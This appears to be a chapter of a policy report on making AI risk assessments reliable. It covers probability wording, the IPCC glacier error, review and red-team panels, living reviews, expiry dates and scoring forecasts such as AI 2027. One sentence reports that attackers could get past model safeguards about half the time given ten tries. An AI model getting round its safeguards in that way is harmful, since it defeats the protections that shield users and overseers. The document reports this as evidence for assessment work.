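Developers and officials often say that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, but this is true of nearly everything. In Lohn's terms, the phrase means only that the plausibility is above zero, and it gives no information about belief. A team might use it after long tests with worrying results, or because it ran no tests.

The team can report a test result and its limits, as in "the model failed in all 100 attempts, so its success rate on this test is probably below 4 per cent; we did not try it with better tools". This is better than "we cannot rule out that the model can do this". If nobody has run a test, the report should say so.

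The phrase does have a proper use. A company deciding whether to add safeguards may reasonably act when it can't exclude a danger, as several did in 2025 over biological weapons. An assessment can describe this as a rule for making decisions. The phrase misleads when readers or newspapers take it as a finding that the danger is probable.

### Summaries that drop the caveats

News coverage can quickly change how a published likelihood is stated. In its annual review of November 2026, the cyber centre judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would hit critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. The headline replaced this with "must expect" and widened the forecast from a ransomware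 attack to any AI-powered attack.

Other summaries instead understated the likelihood. The headline on Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, called the event "likely", and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* used the same word in its text. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, so both summaries unintentionally lowered the centre's estimate by up to a third. This was not careless by ordinary standards, because "highly likely" and "likely" are close in everyday English.

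The centre is partly to blame. The headline of its own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years, without giving a likelihood. A newspaper's headline writer could fairly conclude that the centre considered the attacks certain.

Press officers will want a shorter sentence, so the assessment team should write the short version themselves and include the probability in it. "An 80 to 90 per cent chance of an AI-assisted ransomware attack on vital services by the end of 2028" is hardly longer than the headlines that appeared. A journalist could still change the likelihood, but only by altering a figure, and most are more careful with figures than with words such as "probably".

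The authors should also approve the summary, the press release and the minister's opening remarks before release, so that the caveats don't disappear as they did from the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. They can test the summary by giving it alone to a colleague who has not read the report and asking for the probability and date of each main finding, and how good the evidence is. If the colleague's answers differ from the full text, the summary needs another draft.

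## Reviewing, updating and scoring the assessment

A colleague who reads only the summary can judge whether it is clear, but not whether its findings are true. Checking the findings takes outside reviewers, and authors who act on their comments. One well-known error in a government-backed assessment reached publication even though two reviewers had questioned it.

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

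The IPCC's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, Graham Cogley and three other researchers traced the date to a 1999 magazine article. The next sentence in the IPCC volume, about the ice shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, seemed to come from an older report that gave the year as 2350.

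After the error came to light, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body run by the world's science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), reconstructs what happened from the IPCC's log of review comments and replies. Six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz pointed out that the glaciers could not both vanish by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version, but they changed nothing in response to either comment.

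The Indian government had more success when it objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The authors took it out of the summary but left it in the chapter. Mail & Guardian reported that it appeared in none of the four summaries that governments approve. According to IPCC (2010), part of it remained in the volume's longer technical summary. An AI team can avoid this by listing every place a claim appears, so that an objection to one copy prompts a check of the others.

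The IPCC's leaders admitted in January 2010 that the estimate was "poorly substantiated". A Dutch government agency checked the impacts volume and concluded that the panel's key findings still stood. But polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science, partly because of a separate row over leaked emails between researchers.

The fourth assessment's drafts drew about 90,000 comments, and the authors had little time to deal with them. Each chapter's review editors were supposed to make sure the authors answered the comments, but didn't always insist. The council recommended that the editors write a short list of the most serious objections. Authors would answer those in detail, respond briefly to other substantive comments and ignore comments about spelling.

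The council also noted that the scientists in charge of each volume chose its review editors, so the review was not truly independent. The US National Research Council gives this job to a separate committee of about 30 people, which reports to its governing board. An AI assessment could manage with three outsiders, as long as someone other than the team's chair appoints them and they can hold back a finding until the authors have answered objections to it.

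### Following a claim back to its source

Reviewers reading a whole chapter cannot trace every reference. For each claim in the summary, somebody who did not write it should find the supporting sentence or figure in the cited source, then follow that source's citations back to the people who made the measurement. The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, for example, came from a news article about another outlet's report on METR's results. A government should get METR's own numbers before relying on the figure.

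An assessment of AI can't limit its evidence to peer-reviewed journals, because so much of that evidence appears first in company posts and testers' reports. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. In the IPCC's third assessment, journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the volume on physical science but only 36 per cent in the one on cutting emissions. The panel's rules required authors to flag sources without peer review, but the InterAcademy Council found few such flags in the fourth assessment, so a rule like that needs someone to enforce it. Bommasani lists the criteria for sources in the *International AI Safety Report*: originality, impact, and openness about methods, limits and opposing views. An assessment team could publish its judgements on these points for the ten or so sources that matter most.

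### Checking a draft that a language model wrote

Sarma and colleagues drafted their RAND report mainly with language models and are unusually open about the errors they caught. The drafts contained references to papers that did not exist, wrong publication years and quotations attributed to the wrong people. Some passages presented outdated information as current, confused distinct ideas or made sources' claims sound more certain than they were. Before publication, each of the four co-authors independently checked every reference.

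Checking only a sample of references misses many errors. If six of a report's 300 references are wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has a 53 per cent chance of finding no errors.

A citation to a paper that doesn't exist is the easiest error to find. Exaggerated confidence is harder to find because the reference is real and on topic, so the reviewer has to read the source and check whether it makes the claim as strongly as the draft does. People also exaggerate, but a clumsy sentence in a human draft often shows that the writer was unsure, whereas language models write just as fluently without evidence as with it.

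Sarma and colleagues also used language models for some of the checking. That is sensible for confirming that a paper exists, but riskier for judging whether a summary is fair, since the checking model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the draft. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the errors pushed their analysis in one direction. Reviewers should still ask what is missing, because a model drafting from its training data has no information about the latest few months, and readers notice omissions less easily than mistakes.

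### A team with the job of disagreeing

Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasts to get the same kind of adversarial scrutiny as economic and climate models. One way to do this is to ask a small team to make the best case that a finding is wrong.

The most famous attempt went badly. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outsiders led by the historian Richard Pipes, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Most of the panel's members already thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in secret use. Many of Team B's fears turned out to be exaggerated.

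The team needs people who really disagree with the draft, rather than neutral people told to play devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when they faced a real dissenter than when they faced someone playing the part. To avoid the one-sidedness of Team B, an AI assessment could use two pairs of people, one convinced that the draft exaggerates the danger and the other convinced that it understates the danger. Each pair would have two weeks, and the same evidence as the authors, to challenge the three findings that a minister is most likely to act on.

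The assessment should print reviewers' objections next to the authors' replies. Bommasani describes how IPCC reports attach dissenting comments from reviewers as well as authors. This adds a few pages, but it protects the authors if a dissenter turns out to be right, because readers can see that the authors considered the point and why they rejected it.

### Whether governments should approve the text

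The last step before the IPCC publishes a report is political. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, scientists draft a summary, revise it after thousands of comments, then go through it line by line with government delegates until everyone agrees. *The Politics of Approval* explains that delegates fight hard over the wording because the sentences end up in ministers' speeches and in climate negotiations. Governments only "accept" the full report, without debating its wording. After that, according to IPCC (2024), authors may change its substance only to make it consistent with the summary, and must list the changes in writing. The negotiated summary can therefore lead to changes in the science behind it, though readers can see which ones.

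Approval gives governments a sense of ownership. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that her delegation agreed to. The authors can also reject changes that contradict the underlying report. Expecting hostile readers can also improve the work. *Changing climate change* describes how scientists prepared to defend the carbon budget, the idea that total carbon dioxide emissions largely determine how far the planet warms. Review comments had warned them that some governments disliked it, so they prepared the underlying chapter sentence by sentence. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage in 2013, but governments approved it, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

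Negotiation has weakened other findings. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* was the only news organisation in the room when 195 countries approved the 2023 summary. Using its account, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway were among the countries that had significantly altered the text. During the same round of reports, fossil-fuel producers succeeded in removing references to the need to phase out those fuels, according to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*. The talks also favour delegations that can work long hours. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) describes delegates working until 2 a.m. and then carrying on, and the InterAcademy Council warned that countries with large delegations can end up with the most influence.

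Government approval pushes a summary towards what the delegates want, which can make it more alarming rather than softer. The Dutch agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts emphasised harm more than the underlying volume did, and governments had agreed to that approach.

Line-by-line approval is a poor choice for a national AI assessment, because only one government has to accept the result and its ministers may be the people a finding embarrasses. An international assessment has more to gain from governments' sense of ownership, but written comments can provide some of the benefit with less effort. A written comment from India got the glacier claim out of the summary before delegates met to approve it. The InterAcademy Council recommended that governments submit all their comments in writing beforehand. If the team also publishes those comments, outsiders can see who asked for what.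 *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) used governments' written comments on an IPCC draft to study how national interests shape attempts to influence it.

### What an evidence cut-off costs

A team needs a cut-off date for new developments, or it would never finish. While Sarma and colleagues were working on their report, four leading developers released major models within 25 days, and two more models appeared within minutes of each other during peer review. The team also needs a cut-off so that reviewers comment on the same text that the authors are revising.

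The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* stopped taking evidence in December 2025 and appeared two months later, which is quick for a document with more than 30 writers. Even so, if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by nearly half in those two months, and then tenfold in the year before the next edition. Most of the problem is therefore the wait between editions rather than the delay before publication.

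The first edition was due in January 2025, and its writing period ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of earlier systems in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, left the chapters unchanged and added a signed note at the front saying that the results suggested progress might stay fast or even speed up. This was a good solution because readers could tell one scientist's quick reaction from a text that dozens of people had reviewed, but anyone who opened the report at the chapter on capabilities would have missed the note.

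Bengio's team then published two "Key Updates" in 2025. The first, in October, covered capabilities, including progress in mathematics and programming, and the risks that came with them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reviewed what researchers, companies and governments were doing to manage the risks. It reported, for example, that attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time given ten tries.

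Each update dealt with one subject and left the rest of the main report alone, so a smaller group could write it quickly. The checking was probably lighter too. Besides the government nominees, the second update names three people who gave feedback, while Bengio and colleagues list nearly 50 reviewing organisations and dozens of individuals for the full 2026 report. Lighter checking seems reasonable for a short document, provided the document tells readers about the difference.

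### What medicine has learned about living reviews

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer. A systematic review gathers all the trials of a treatment and judges what they show together. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 such reviews to see how quickly new evidence put them out of date. Half lasted about five and a half years or more, but 23 per cent needed updating within two years, and 7 per cent were already out of date when they were published.

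Reviewers keep a living review up to date by searching for new trials on a fixed schedule, often every month. They rewrite the conclusions only if new evidence would change them or make them noticeably more or less certain. The World Health Organization ran its guidance on Covid drugs this way. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of getting worse.

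Living reviews take a lot of staff time. Somebody has to run the search every month, even though it often finds nothing, and specialists who can judge a new trial must be available at short notice for years. Living reviews therefore make sense only for questions where a decision depends on the answer, the evidence is still weak and more is on its way. Many questions about frontier AI meet that description, but a team that tried to keep all its findings continuously up to date would soon have no time for other work.

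Frequent updating can also mislead. If researchers test accumulating data for a useless drug ten times, each time with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the drug has about a 19 per cent chance of appearing to work at least once. A team that revises its AI forecasts after every surprising model will make the same mistake, so it is better to wait for a second result that points the same way, unless the first shows an immediate danger.

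AI test results are also harder to pool than drug trials, because testers replace their tasks every year or so, while trials of a drug usually measure similar outcomes. New evidence is harder to anticipate too. Public registers show which drug trials are under way, but AI developers announce models with little warning.

### A schedule that a small team could keep

A workable compromise is to leave most of the assessment unchanged and update only the parts that go out of date. The intervals below are suggestions that a team could adjust to its budget.

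| Part | What it contains | Normal update | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | Definitions, how systems and safeguards work, how good the evidence is | Every year | 15 months after publication |
| Table of fast-moving figures | Time horizons, test scores and adoption rates, each with its source and date of measurement | Every month | Three months after measurement |
| Headline judgements | Likelihoods and confidence levels | With the main report | On the date printed beside each one |
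| Short update | Up to five pages on one subject | Within 14 days of an indicator reaching its threshold | When the next main report appears |

Expiry dates matter because old findings look just like new ones. The 2026 safety report, published in February, found that the best systems could complete two-hour software tasks half the time. Sarma and colleagues note that METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours the previous December, yet an official who opened the report in October would have seen no sign that its figure was out of date. The expiry date should reflect how fast the subject changes. A three-month limit on task-length figures would be slightly shorter than the latest estimate of their doubling time, so an unexpired figure should be off by less than a factor of two if the trend holds. A finding about how experts judge evidence might last five years. When a date passes,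 the team should either renew the finding or mark it on the website as expired, meaning that it may still be true but the team no longer vouches for it.

The team also needs a public change log, which gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason. An entry might read:

> On 12 March 2027, we changed "about one working week" to "about two working weeks" in finding 4 because we ran the same test on a newer model. Our forecast for December has not changed.

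The reason for a change is the important part of its log entry, because a figure can change even when AI capabilities have not. METR's correction in March 2026 shortened some time horizons, and without an explanation a reader might have thought that the models had got worse. Changes of scope belong in the log as well. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition with a useful page of developments since the previous one, but that page does not mention that they dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The explanation is in a footnote on the page before, where a reader comparing the two editions could easily miss it.

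One named person should be able to correct a plain error on the day somebody reports it. In 2010, when the IPCC made its major decisions at annual meetings, the InterAcademy Council recommended a small executive committee that could, among other things, approve minor corrections between those meetings. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* reports that the changes following the IPCC's errors included a task force to restore the panel's credibility.

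All of this requires a few permanent staff, but governments usually break up the team once the report is out. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that models of AI risk need institutions that can maintain them. Four or five people could probably run the schedule in the table, with reviewers on call for the short updates. If the budget can't cover that, it would be better to drop the monthly table than to let it go out of date.

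### Keeping score

To learn how accurate its judgements are, the team can publish a register with the report, listing every judgement that someone could later mark right or wrong. Each entry would give the judgement's exact wording, probability range and deadline, and name the outside body that will decide whether it was right. National audit offices would be a natural choice because they are used to giving governments unwelcome findings.

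Suppose the register has ten statements the team called "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent on the American scale. If the team is well calibrated, about six to eight should come true. If all ten came true, that would suggest the team was too cautious, and if only three did, that it was too bold.

Chance has a large effect on so few statements, though. If each independently has a 67.5 per cent chance of coming true, the middle of the range, even a perfectly calibrated team would see fewer than six or more than eight come true 31 per cent of the time.

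A single miss is even weaker evidence of a team's quality. Suppose a good team's "likely" events happen 67.5 per cent of the time and a poor team's only half the time. The good team will still miss on 32.5 per cent of its "likely" statements. A minister who began by thinking her team was as likely to be good as poor should, after one miss, raise her estimate that it is poor from 50 per cent to 61 per cent. She would need about 50 statements to tell the two apart reliably.

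Misses at the ends of the probability scale are much more informative than misses near the middle. If the team gave an event a 2 per cent chance and it happened within the year, something very unusual may have occurred, but it is usually more likely that the team's estimate was wrong.

Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. If progress is twice as fast as the team expected, its forecasts about programming, mathematics and hacking may all be too low, so 50 forecasts could amount to only a handful of separate tests. The register should therefore include some forecasts that don't depend directly on the pace of progress, such as whether a law will pass or how many hospitals will buy a product.

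A team that knows it will be scored may also fill the register with safe statements. "AI systems will score higher on programming tests next year" is almost certain to come true, so it is uninformative. The scorer can catch this by comparing the team's Brier score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. If the team doesn't score better than the rule, its expertise is adding little to the forecasts, although it may still help to explain them.

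The best public example of scoring comes from outside government. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years, with figures for several benchmarks. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the measures it could quantify had advanced about two thirds as fast as in the story, while most of the other predictions were roughly on track.

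Grading predictions by pace gives more information than marking each one right or wrong. In the story, AI agents scored 85 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score at the end of the year was 80.9 per cent. Simply marking that prediction wrong would treat it the same as a forecast of 20 per cent or one that was ten years out. Readers can also use the pace to roughly adjust later dates. If progress continued at two thirds of the speed in the story, events that it placed 32 months after publication would take 48.

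The grading has weaknesses that a government should avoid. The group marked its own work and chose how to combine very different measures into one figure. The story followed a single path without giving a probability for each event, so nobody could use it to check the group's calibration. Eight or nine months is also a short test. The group's lead forecaster soon moved his own date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, so a reader who had used the two-thirds figure to push every later date back would have been revising in the opposite direction from him.
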